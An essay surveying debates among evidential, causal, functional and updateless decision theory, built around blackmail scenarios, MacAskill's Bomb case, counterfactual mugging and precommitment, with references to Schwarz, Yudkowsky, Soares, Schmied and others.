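Philosophers have debated a similar comparison in Arntzenius's example about baseball bets. Someone with foreknowledge tells the agent whether she will win or lose her bet. Given either message, a bet on the Red Sox has the better expected return, so EDT recommends it, but agents who bet this way tend to lose money in the long run. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), reply that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed also denies that these agents *foreseeably* do worse, because the other bet never has the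 better expected return given what they know when they choose. Schwarz grants this in a reply to Ahmed, but asks why a decision rule should be judged by its expected payoff at the time of decision, calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities. That is EDT's own standard, so using it to argue for EDT is circular. Defending EDT by counting only the homeowners with letters is circular in the same way.

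Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, take up David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain he will choose the same way each time.

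If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. Payers are tortured exactly as often as everyone else and just see more red lights, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT here.

Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation relies on a disputed assumption about how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. On one minority view, he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once, and EDT then recommends not paying. They avoid this problem by making one round's light bright and the other's dim, with a second coin deciding the order, so that no two experiences are alike. Paying then lowers his probability of torture from 90% to about 86.7%. They also concede that a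 ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements because these sometimes forbid every available act. In reply to the general charge, Ahmed has said that a theory deserves comparison with an ostrich only if it recommends tampering with one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and that EDT doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein don't dispute the definition, but say that paying for a less informative light is foolish whatever one calls it.

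An EDT homeowner who knows that she would pay on reading the letter should be willing, beforehand, to spend up to $900 to have her mail destroyed unread. This would be a mistake if free information could never hurt, but Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that it may sometimes hurt, and that looking first is rational only when it lets an agent make her act depend on the answer to a question. If that is right, avoiding the letter isn't irrational in itself. But the homeowner would avoid it only because she would pay after reading it, and a CDT or FDT agent can read the same letter without paying.

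### What updateless EDT gets wrong

An evidentialist could accept all these criticisms and move to updateless EDT, under which John would also keep his dollar, because his policy is no evidence about the coin. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a case where this isn't enough. Half of a population of robots value smoking at +10, and the other half at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether they smoke or not, and each loses 100. The robots use their preferences to calculate what to do, but have no beliefs about which preferences they have and can't observe their own calculations. For a smoke-lover, smoking would therefore be evidence that it is on the list. Under EDT, smoke-lovers smoke hardly more often than they would by random experiment, and miss out on a pleasure that would do them no harm. Under CDT, they smoke. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't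 help, because the robots have no earlier, more ignorant point of view from which smoking would stop being evidence that they are on the list.

The post's author admits that this is a bad way to design an agent. A commenter proposed different payoffs for the same robots, under which a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter is going to kill it and loses 90 if not. Only smoke-lovers would want to smoke, and the hunter kills all of them, so an EDT smoke-lover correctly expects to gain 10. A CDT smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list expects to lose 40, so it abstains. Another commenter defended CDT's answer, arguing that a robot without introspection shouldn't act on information it doesn't have. If the trouble comes from agents not knowing what they want, it doesn't affect the homeowner, who knows she wants to keep her house and her $1,000.

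## Can precommitment, reputation or pride do the same work?

A CDT agent refuses XOR blackmail but pays in mechanical blackmail. She could also refuse mechanical blackmail, while still updating on the letter, if she had precommitted, had a reputation to protect or hated giving in. Several philosophers evaluate an agent's plans or dispositions instead of her individual acts. They disagree about whether refusing is rational once a letter has come, even when they agree that it is good to be the kind of agent who refuses.

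### Binding oneself

A victim can precommit by telling her bank to block the transfer. As in retro blackmail, CDT recommends such protection only if it can still affect the blackmailer's prediction.

Some philosophers think an ideal agent could bind herself just by resolving to do something. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need this capacity, because without it they can reason their way into disastrous sequences of choices. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, has some sympathy with this. But he says that a bound agent doesn't decide anything when the time comes, because she has turned her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without consulting its own information and goals. So a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but she couldn't rationally decide to. The same would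 apply to refusing a blackmailer.

A victim who doesn't expect to be blackmailed has no particular reason to bind herself. Schwarz credits Spohn with suggesting that people should bind themselves to one-box anyway, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. He objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers the usual two boxes, but has put the million in the opaque one only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so agents with a two-boxing disposition leave with $1,001,000 and those who bound themselves to one-box leave with $1,000. Unless the agent knows which demon she is more likely to meet, she can't tell whether binding herself is a good idea.

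A commenter replied that people often judge each other's characters before offering trust, much as in Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This reply seems stronger for blackmail than for Newcomb's problem. Real blackmailers have reason to look for people who will pay, and it is hard to think of anyone who rewards people for being easy to blackmail. But this depends on the world the agent lives in, so it can't show that binding oneself is good for every agent in every world.

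### Reputation

The victim might also refuse this blackmailer to discourage later ones. Schwarz's version of the case rules out this motive, but real victims may face later blackmailers.

Suppose that after each encounter there is a probability d that another blackmailer turns up with a new secret, making the same demand and threat. Each one knows how the last encounter ended and expects the same result. If the victim always pays, her expected total loss is

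$1,000 × (1 + d + d² + …) = $1,000 / (1 − d).

If she refuses now, she loses $1,000,000 and nobody tries again.

| Chance of another blackmailer (d) | Expected loss from always paying | Loss from refusing now | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | Paying |
| 99% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Paying |
| 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Either |
| 99.95% | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Refusing |

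She needs to expect about a thousand blackmailers before refusing is worth it. The chance that the current one is the last must be below 0.1%, the demand divided by the damage. FDT's limit on the blackmailer's error rate was the same fraction. The trading agent that would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing needs to expect far fewer blackmailers. It should refuse if d is above one third.

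This calculation assumes that later blackmailers find out whether the victim paid. They would learn of a refusal because the secret would come out, but payments are usually kept secret. If only the current blackmailer knows that she paid, paying doesn't hurt her reputation with anyone else.

Reputation can also fail when the series of blackmailers has a known end. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly 5,000 blackmailers and that the victim follows CDT. She will pay the last one, because there is nobody left to deter. Refusing number 4,999 therefore can't change what happens with number 5,000, so she pays number 4,999 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier blackmailer. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. The argument requires the blackmailers to be sure what she cares about. If they suspect that she might hate paying, she can gain by encouraging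 that suspicion.

### Pride

A person might refuse blackmail because she really hates paying. Schwarz uses this to answer an evolutionary argument for FDT, which says that situations like blackmail have presumably come up often in human history, so evolution should have favored agents who refuse. He replies that evolution could have produced such agents by changing what they want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather he and Stormy both suffer than pay her, then refusing is rational by CDT's standards. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone, as she would an FDT agent. Schwarz recommends Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for a longer version of this explanation.

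Pride would have to be very strong to make the victim refuse in mechanical blackmail. If giving in feels as bad to her as losing $k, paying costs her the equivalent of $1,000 + $k and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she refuses only if k is more than 999,000. Enough spite would also make her refuse. Refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying does and leaves the blackmailer $1,001,000 worse off, so she refuses if each dollar the blackmailer loses is worth more than about 99.8 cents to her.

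Unlike reputation, pride works even if the victim will never meet another blackmailer. It also works in retro blackmail, provided the designers wrote it into the original program, where the researcher can see it. But an agent who lacks pride can't acquire it after the letter arrives, and by CDT's standards she then has no reason to want it, since it would lead her to lose $999,000 more. Deliberately acquiring pride is a form of precommitment and has to happen as early as any other.

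A proud agent also decides on different grounds than an FDT agent. An FDT agent pays a blackmailer who mistakenly threatens 1% of refusers. A sufficiently proud agent refuses, and ends up worse off in money terms. But she pays an accurate blackmailer if the secret is so damaging that exposure would be worse for her than the blow to her pride. An FDT agent would refuse that blackmailer if the blackmailer's error rate was low enough.

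Writers on nuclear deterrence also faced the problem of making a costly response credible. Zagare (2023) complains that classical deterrence theory assumes players are rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others. He quotes Brodie's 1959 statement that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Changing the payoffs would remove the contradiction, because retaliation would be rational for a state that valued revenge enough. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions the possible obstacle that rationality requires more than serving whatever ends one happens to have, and that a truly rational agent couldn't have senseless, destructive revenge as an end.

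Even if revenge is a legitimate end, this remedy doesn't settle the original dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate a victim who cares about dollars. Schwarz shows how to build a different agent who refuses, but he still thinks the original victim should pay.

### Is the act rational, or only the disposition?

Philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, using nuclear retaliation as the example. A country might prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would only add useless harm. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), Lewis says that, paradoxically, it seems that forming the intention may be right and fulfilling it wrong. He notes that Kenny avoided the paradox by concluding that forming the intention is wrong, and Gauthier by concluding that fulfilling it is right.

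On Gauthier's early view, a blackmail victim who has good reason to be a refuser acts rationally when she refuses, even if refusing harms her. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks this principle with a case that closely resembles a mistaken blackmail letter. Two men on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave, so the other turns himself into someone who ignores threats, which should protect him. But in a momentary lapse the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut and die.

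Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition that it is then irrational to act on. He reports that Gauthier once accepted the conclusion about the coconut but later changed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier says his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier work, including his 1984 paper on deterrence. His later test is roughly whether an agent does better by carrying out her plan than if she had never adopted it.

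Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test. He is dying in a desert, and a driver who can predict him will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. Even after paying, he is far better off than if he had been someone who wouldn't pay. A refuser who is sent a blackmail letter by mistake fails the test. She would have lost $1,000 if she had never been a refuser, and now she is about to lose $1,000,000. So under Gauthier's later theory, people should keep assurances that have worked but not carry out threats that have failed. UDT recommends both that the hitchhiker pay and that the victim refuse, if the predictors are accurate enough.

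McClennen defended a more general kind of steadfastness in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "resolute" chooser adopts a plan and later follows it because she adopted it, even if another act then looks better. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys two kinds of argument that a rational agent can do this. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider the plan. The other is that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure for deliberating, even when it leads to an act that the agent currently ranks below another.

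The argument against reconsidering has some force in mechanical blackmail, because the victim learns nothing from the letter that her plan didn't allow for. She knew that a mistaken letter was possible and decided in advance how to respond. But a victim can be resolute only if she already has a plan, and someone who never thought about blackmail until the letter came doesn't have one.

Cohesive decision theory, proposed in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), removes this requirement. It tells an agent to act as she *would* have bound herself to act, whether or not she ever had the chance. Meacham arrived at it by considering an argument that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had made in defense of standard decision theory. They argued that leading agents to disaster doesn't count against a rule if it happens only when the agents can't bind themselves. By that standard, mechanical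 blackmail doesn't count against CDT, because a CDT agent who could bind herself in time would escape. Meacham argues that the standard has surprising consequences in other debates, and suggests rejecting it.

Under his theory, which is very close to UDT, refusing is rational. The theory has causal and evidential versions but no equivalent of subjunctive dependence, so the causal version must specify when the imaginary binding takes place. In retro blackmail, the causal version recommends refusing only if the binding would have changed the code the researcher reads.

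Will MacAskill's global version of CDT, as Elias Schmied describes it in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), applies CDT's test to acts, rules, dispositions and personalities alike. The best disposition for a blackmail victim is to refuse, because having it early enough deters blackmailers from sending letters. Once a letter has come, though, she only has to decide whether to pay, and global CDT agrees with ordinary CDT that she should. The two verdicts are compatible because the best disposition can lead to an act that isn't the best one available.

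### One commitment for every case

Schmied wants to keep this separation and still get everything FDT recommends. His proposal, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and his own Substack, begins with a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and who loses slightly by making the threat. Everyone agrees it would be good to precommit to refusing. Since nobody can list all such situations beforehand, Schmied suggests making one commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to.

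He calls this "the great commitment". "Commitment theory" would be the study of what it covers and of how people should force their future selves to be irrational, while decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational. Schmied says that the commitment is tautologically good, and that anyone who makes it has in effect become an FDT agent. They needn't believe that they can change the past, that there are alternate realities, or that a seemingly absurd choice is rational.

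According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, agents need only behave *as if* they had committed themselves. In Schmied's version, the agent actually makes the commitment on a particular day, so a prediction could have been made before then.

Suppose a victim who follows CDT considers the great commitment on Tuesday, and a blackmailer finished studying her on Monday. For the same reason as in retro blackmail, CDT recommends that she exclude Monday's blackmailer and commit only against those who make their predictions later. An FDT agent makes no such exception, provided that Monday's prediction depended on her decision function. So the commitment is clearly good by CDT's standards only if it is narrower than FDT, because a CDT agent would want to strike out the clause needed to match FDT.

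Yudkowsky raised this problem in a comment on the proposal. He says a CDT agent who makes the commitment ends up with "Son-of-CDT", the theory a CDT agent would adopt for its future self. This theory isn't FDT, he adds, and it loses races to commit first. Schmied replies that people hardly face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That is plausible for people today, but his example contains a near-perfect predictor, who could have studied the victim before she heard of the commitment. His reply also doesn't apply to the trading agent, because the researcher has its original code.

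A victim who learns of the great commitment only after receiving the blackmail letter is in a similar position. FDT recommends that she refuse, but CDT gives her no reason to commit at that point. More generally, another reader points out that the commitment would make people updateless only about what they learn after making it. He thinks this is partly good, since it avoids strange reasoning about controlling whether one exists.

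### Without the metaphysics?

FDT's most controversial assumption is subjunctive dependence. Schmied treats the question of how to work out a choice's consequences as separate from commitment, and leaves it to the debate between CDT and EDT. If the blackmailer makes her prediction after the agent commits, commitment is enough, since CDT and EDT agents would both sign the lawyer's contract in advance.

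But suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a twin that someone else built independently. A CDT agent sees no benefit in committing to cooperate, because her commitment can't affect the twin. An FDT agent cooperates if her choice and the twin's depend on the same function. Schmied says CDT could handle such cases with logical counterfactuals, but these bring back the counterpossibles that Schwarz objected to.

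Schmied concedes in a footnote to the LessWrong version that his reframing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics. The description of his series *Decision theory and metaphysics* says that the full theory doesn't make sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend. He offers the reframing mainly to bring the two camps into agreement about "all actual decisions". He may be nearly right about ordinary people who commit before anyone has studied them.

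They would also have to keep the commitment. Schmied compares making the commitment to telling oneself to get up early, and admits that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it with their life at stake, as MacAskill's Bomb case would require. One reader said that he would give up a few hundred dollars for his past self but would not burn to death for him. A rather weak resolution could be enough to deter the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail. If she knows that the victim has a 1% chance of sticking to it, starting the program gains her an average of $990 from payment and loses her an average of $10,000 from refusal. If the researcher in the trading agent's story cared only about her average winnings, it would take a 40% chance of refusal to deter her.

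Some people who accept much of the proposal objected to its use of the word "rational". Until someone rules out a better account, in which an agent always does what is rational, Wei Dai doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied answers that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks that which act is rational and which decision algorithm is rational are separate questions, and that Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

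Yudkowsky replies that Easwaran has misdescribed FDT. He says the agent's algorithm is fixed and the agent works out which output it should have, rather than comparing algorithms it might run, so for him there is only one question. Schmied also disagrees with Easwaran, because FDT's supporters claim that refusing is the correct act, and Schmied thinks they are right. But commitment theory alone doesn't give the victim that reason to refuse. It explains why she was wise to make the commitment. Once the letter has come, the only reason it offers for keeping the commitment is loyalty to her past self.

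## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

According to UDT and FDT, refusing is rational even for a victim who has already received the letter and never committed herself to anything. A follower of either theory therefore can't admit that paying would be the rational act, as an agent who refuses out of loyalty to an earlier commitment can.

### A demand for one dollar

Schwarz asks readers to imagine an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. As in his version of the standard case, she is extremely reliable but not infallible, and nothing like this will happen to the victim again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers seldom bother people who refuse, but he can't see how that matters to someone who has already been threatened, since "not being blackmailed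 isn't on the table" for them.

The small demand makes refusing look worse, but it also means FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is very accurate. If ruin would cost $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 100,000 people who would refuse. If the demand were $99,000, the agent would refuse even if 98 in 100 such people were threatened. A commenter raised this point against Schwarz in 2022. He answered that FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar if the error rate is low enough, which is all his example requires.

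He admits that the example isn't much of an objection. He calls refusing insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares call paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgment from premises that both accept.

His other objection concerns what FDT measures. The expected utility of an act is normally an average over the ways things might go if the agent performed it, and she performs it in all of them. FDT's figure for refusing includes cases in which she doesn't refuse. When the blackmailer threatens 0.05% of refusers by mistake, the expected loss is $500, but no letter comes in 99.95% of the cases behind that figure, so there is nothing to refuse. If the blackmailer is perfect, she refuses in none of the cases. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't just be CDT with unusual opinions about what would happen if the agent refused, since she would refuse in every case that supposition covers. He advises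 Yudkowsky and Soares to say outright that they are supposing something about FDT's output and not about the act.

They could accept this advice without changing much, because their rule already intervenes on the output. But accepting it makes the recommendation sound less natural. An FDT agent believes as firmly as anyone that a victim who refuses after getting a letter can expect to lose $1,000,000, but she doesn't use that number when she decides.

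### Bomb

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known case against this way of deciding. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her behavior again.

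FDT recommends taking Left. To compare the two choices, suppose that the agent counts burning to death as a loss of $1 trillion.

| Probabilities she uses | Expected loss from taking Left | Expected loss from taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | One trillionth of a dollar | About $100 |
| Updated on the bomb | $1 trillion | $100 |

An agent who would take Left even if she saw a bomb there will almost certainly find the box empty and pay nothing, while one who would take Right will almost certainly find a bomb in Left and pay $100. Under the prior, Left is therefore better unless she values the loss from burning to death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If ten billion people who would take Left each faced the predictor once a second, one would die about every three million years on average. But this agent can see the bomb, and under both CDT and EDT she should pay the $100.

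A commenter on the essay pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the prediction doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to a bomb, and FDT recommends taking Right when there is a bomb. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

MacAskill thinks FDT breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He says a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well if someone objects that nobody should be completely certain about the world. Refusing to pay after a mistaken letter in mechanical blackmail also breaks the principle, because the victim knows that the program is running and what it will cost her.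 Supporters of UDT can reply that the principle assumes updating, since the agent is certain only after she has looked in the box. That is true, but most people find the principle more obvious than any argument for UDT.

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which adds a variation where everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes the agent only if he expects her to cut off her own leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years later. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if she values waking up more than the leg.

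This agent is awake because the predictor was right about her, so she is better off than if she had been someone who wouldn't cut off her leg. The agent who takes Left and burns has gained nothing from her disposition, because the predictor was wrong about her. Under Gauthier's later test, it would therefore be rational to cut off the leg but not to take Left, just as it is rational to pay the hitchhiker's driver but not to refuse after a mistaken letter.

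### What the defenders reply

Demski answered in a comment on MacAskill's essay that UDT "gets the most utility" in a clear sense, because it gets the highest expected value under its own prior. The description of Bomb supplies a prior by including the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do under that whole procedure. By this standard, condemning FDT because of the bomb is like condemning a good bet because it lost. But the agent looking at the bomb still has a decision to make, unlike someone who has already lost a bet.

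MacAskill had seen this suggestion before he published, and he replied with an example about sandwiches. Someone expected to like avocado more than hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says she should choose avocado if she is judged by her prior. Demski points out that UDT evaluates responses to information, and even under the prior, the best response to learning that one prefers hummus is to choose it. So the example fails. An FDT agent takes an umbrella when she sees rain for the same reason. Everyday choices therefore can't show whether to use the prior or the updated probabilities, because both give the same answer.

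The complaint that CDT agents imagine impossible worlds, which Schwarz disputes anyway, is of little use here. It has some force if the predictor is perfect, because then nobody ever refuses after getting a letter. But the predictor in Bomb can make mistakes, so taking a box with a bomb in it is possible, though extremely unlikely. A defender can say that the agent should concentrate on the cases where the prediction depends on her choice, since nearly all cases are like this. But if she is going to take Left, the bomb in front of her shows that her case is an exception.

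FDT agents also don't want to become a different kind of agent. In Bomb, as with the lawyer's contract, a CDT agent would pay beforehand for something that forced her to take Left and then pay far more to escape it, while an FDT agent would do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favor that its followers don't need binding precommitments. This is an advantage, because binding oneself and then buying one's way out is expensive. However, it isn't good evidence that a theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", which says to choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. An agent who followed it would choose "keep my theory" over "replace my theory".

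### Counterfactual mugging

In Bomb, and in blackmail by a fallible predictor, a refuser is harmed only if the predictor makes a mistake. Counterfactual mugging, Wei Dai's first example, involves no such mistake. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands on one side, he asks the agent for $100, and if it lands on the other, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts she would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, but once he has asked her for the money, paying only costs her $100.

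Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to precommit. She will never meet the predictor again. He also stipulates that, if there are many quantum worlds, the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of them, so she wins the prize in almost none. He then asks whether giving up the $100 could still count as winning.

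When a blackmailer is a perfect predictor, a defender of refusing can say that refusers never get letters, so refusing never harms them. Paying in counterfactual mugging has no such defense. The coin alone determines whether the predictor asks for money, and half of all payers lose $100 although nobody has made a mistake. An agent who has been asked can pay or keep her money without contradicting anything in the story. So if she pays, it must be for the sake of money in a world she knows isn't actual. She could accept FDT's whole account of subjunctive dependence and still keep her $100, as long as she updates on the coin.

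One commenter on Nesov's post argued that she should pay because she has reason to want to be the sort of person who does. Anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, he said, should do X when Y arises. Another commenter compared the predictor to a neighbor, Bob, who spends $100 while you are out to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would feel they owed it to him. But as someone replied, you have a long relationship with Bob and might want him to do you such favors again, and Nesov's story excludes such motives.

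A third commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay. Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (A commenter who did the sum got 9/29, or 31%, by treating the $100 as if it were $1,000.)

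No-mega makes Demski's standard hard to apply outside a story. An agent who has met Nesov's predictor knows that she isn't dealing with No-mega. If she uses that knowledge, she has updated on it, but if she ignores it, whether she should pay depends on how likely she once was to meet No-mega instead. In a puzzle, the author can specify the prior, but a real victim of blackmail would have to decide for herself how far back to set it and which other blackmailers to include.

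### Who does better?

FDT's supporters often argue that people who follow it end up richer. Suppose a blackmailer considers a million people who would pay in mechanical blackmail and a million who would refuse. She sends a letter to every payer and, by mistake, to 0.05% of the refusers.

| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who get a letter | 1,000,000 | 500 |
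| Average loss among all of them | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average loss among those with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both sides can accept these figures. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks a somewhat better test would compare how the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. CDT agents generally win by that test, though he says he can't prove it is the right one.

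MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of success: an agent's total utility, her average utility if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and her expected utility at a time they don't specify. He thinks they are mostly asking which theory would give an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she followed it. That is a question about the best procedure for making decisions, whereas CDT and EDT are meant as standards for judging acts. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player needs rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks to achieve it. The best procedure for a human would also consist of rules of thumb, since nobody could constantly do the calculations for CDT, EDT or FDT.

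MacAskill also discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They say it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she lives in, because nobody would want her to follow FDT in a place where people burned its followers at the stake. It also depends on when her parents hear the news. They should be glad that she is known to refuse if no blackmailer has written to her, but they will hope that she pays if a letter has already arrived.

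A commenter on Schwarz's essay proposed treating these problems like software tests, with each problem written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. The best theory would be the one that got the highest score on every test. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. In mechanical blackmail, refusing scores higher if the program starts before the prediction and the blackmailer is accurate enough, but paying scores higher if the program starts when the letter arrives.

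### Fair problems

Every decision theory does badly in some possible situation. For example, a predictor could reward the followers of alphabetical decision theory and punish everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents directly for their decision procedures. They consider it fair to reward or punish agents for their predicted actions, because agents can choose what they do even if they can't choose their decision procedure. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair problems, meaning those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma. MacAskill notes that they admit in a footnote that they can't define this class precisely.

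Mechanical blackmail seems fair in this sense, as retro blackmail did, because the blackmailer cares only about whether the victim will pay.

Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and adds that in the real world philosophers will think FDT's followers silly, which will make them sad. A reply on LessWrong objects that somebody could punish the followers of any theory this way, which is why such problems are called unfair, and that FDT wins in the fair ones. This answers the government example, but Bentham's Bulldog has another argument. CDT gets an agent the most utility if one counts what her act causes, and EDT gets her the most if one counts what her act is evidence for. FDT likewise does best by its own standard, so doing so can't show that the standard is correct.

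Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the word "depends". If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT often does better than FDT in fair problems. If "depends" is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what the agent gets depends partly on the contents of a box that she can't affect. He concludes that there is no independent standard by which FDT does best in every fair problem.

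### Procreation and the engineer

In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have been born, so FDT recommends that she have a child.

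Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to the agent, a miserable life with a child 60, and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended against having children. If FDT recommends having a child, she gets 60. If it recommends against it, she gets 100 × (1 − r) on average. FDT therefore recommends having a child if r is above 40%. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and gets 100.

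Several commenters thought the story was inconsistent because the agent's father would have had the same reason to have a child only if his own father had also followed FDT, and so on back through the family. Whoever started the line had no such reason and should have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the agent has reason to *believe* her father faced the same choice. Another commenter called the comparison between FDT and CDT agents unfair because not having a child threatens the FDT agent's existence but not the CDT agent's. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as the agent, most of the CDT agents would never have been born.

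A case that Schwarz worked out with a commenter avoids the problem about ancestors. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares $11 with $10 and gives her the $9. A CDT agent keeps the $20. Alice gives both the same amount because her payment depends on what FDT recommends, not on what Fred is like, so the CDT agent profits from other people's willingness to pay.

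Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's *own* dispositions, including how seldom blackmailers threaten her. In effect, this means asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. If the agent will face blackmailers who predict it accurately, he would build it to refuse them. But he wouldn't build it to return Alice's $9, because nothing he builds can change what FDT recommends. His choice therefore supports refusing blackmail but not FDT as a whole. It fits better with theories that evaluate the agent's own dispositions, such as Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", which Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed.

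He doesn't think the engineer's choice shows what a victim should do after receiving a letter, because the engineer chooses before any blackmailer has made a prediction. If the agent could phone the engineer after a letter came, and the engineer still wanted her to have as much utility as possible, he would tell her to pay.

### Facts and the meaning of "rational"

Part of the disagreement is about facts, or at least about questions that don't depend on the meaning of "rational". One is whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. He thinks that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to their users, and that physical processes in general run particular algorithms only under an interpretation. If so, what FDT recommends will often be indeterminate.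 Bentham's Bulldog agrees, but a commenter on the blog thinks that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and that David Chalmers's account of computation could settle such cases. People can also disagree about how accurately real blackmailers predict, and whether their predictions depend on how their victims make decisions.

But answering these questions wouldn't settle what to do in Bomb. Both sides can agree that the predictor simulated the agent, that the bomb is real and that the expected losses are as calculated. They disagree about whether the prior or the updated probabilities determine which choice is rational. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not about which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. Schwarz thinks that how an agent got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should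 do in it, while Demski thinks it is part of the problem she has to solve.

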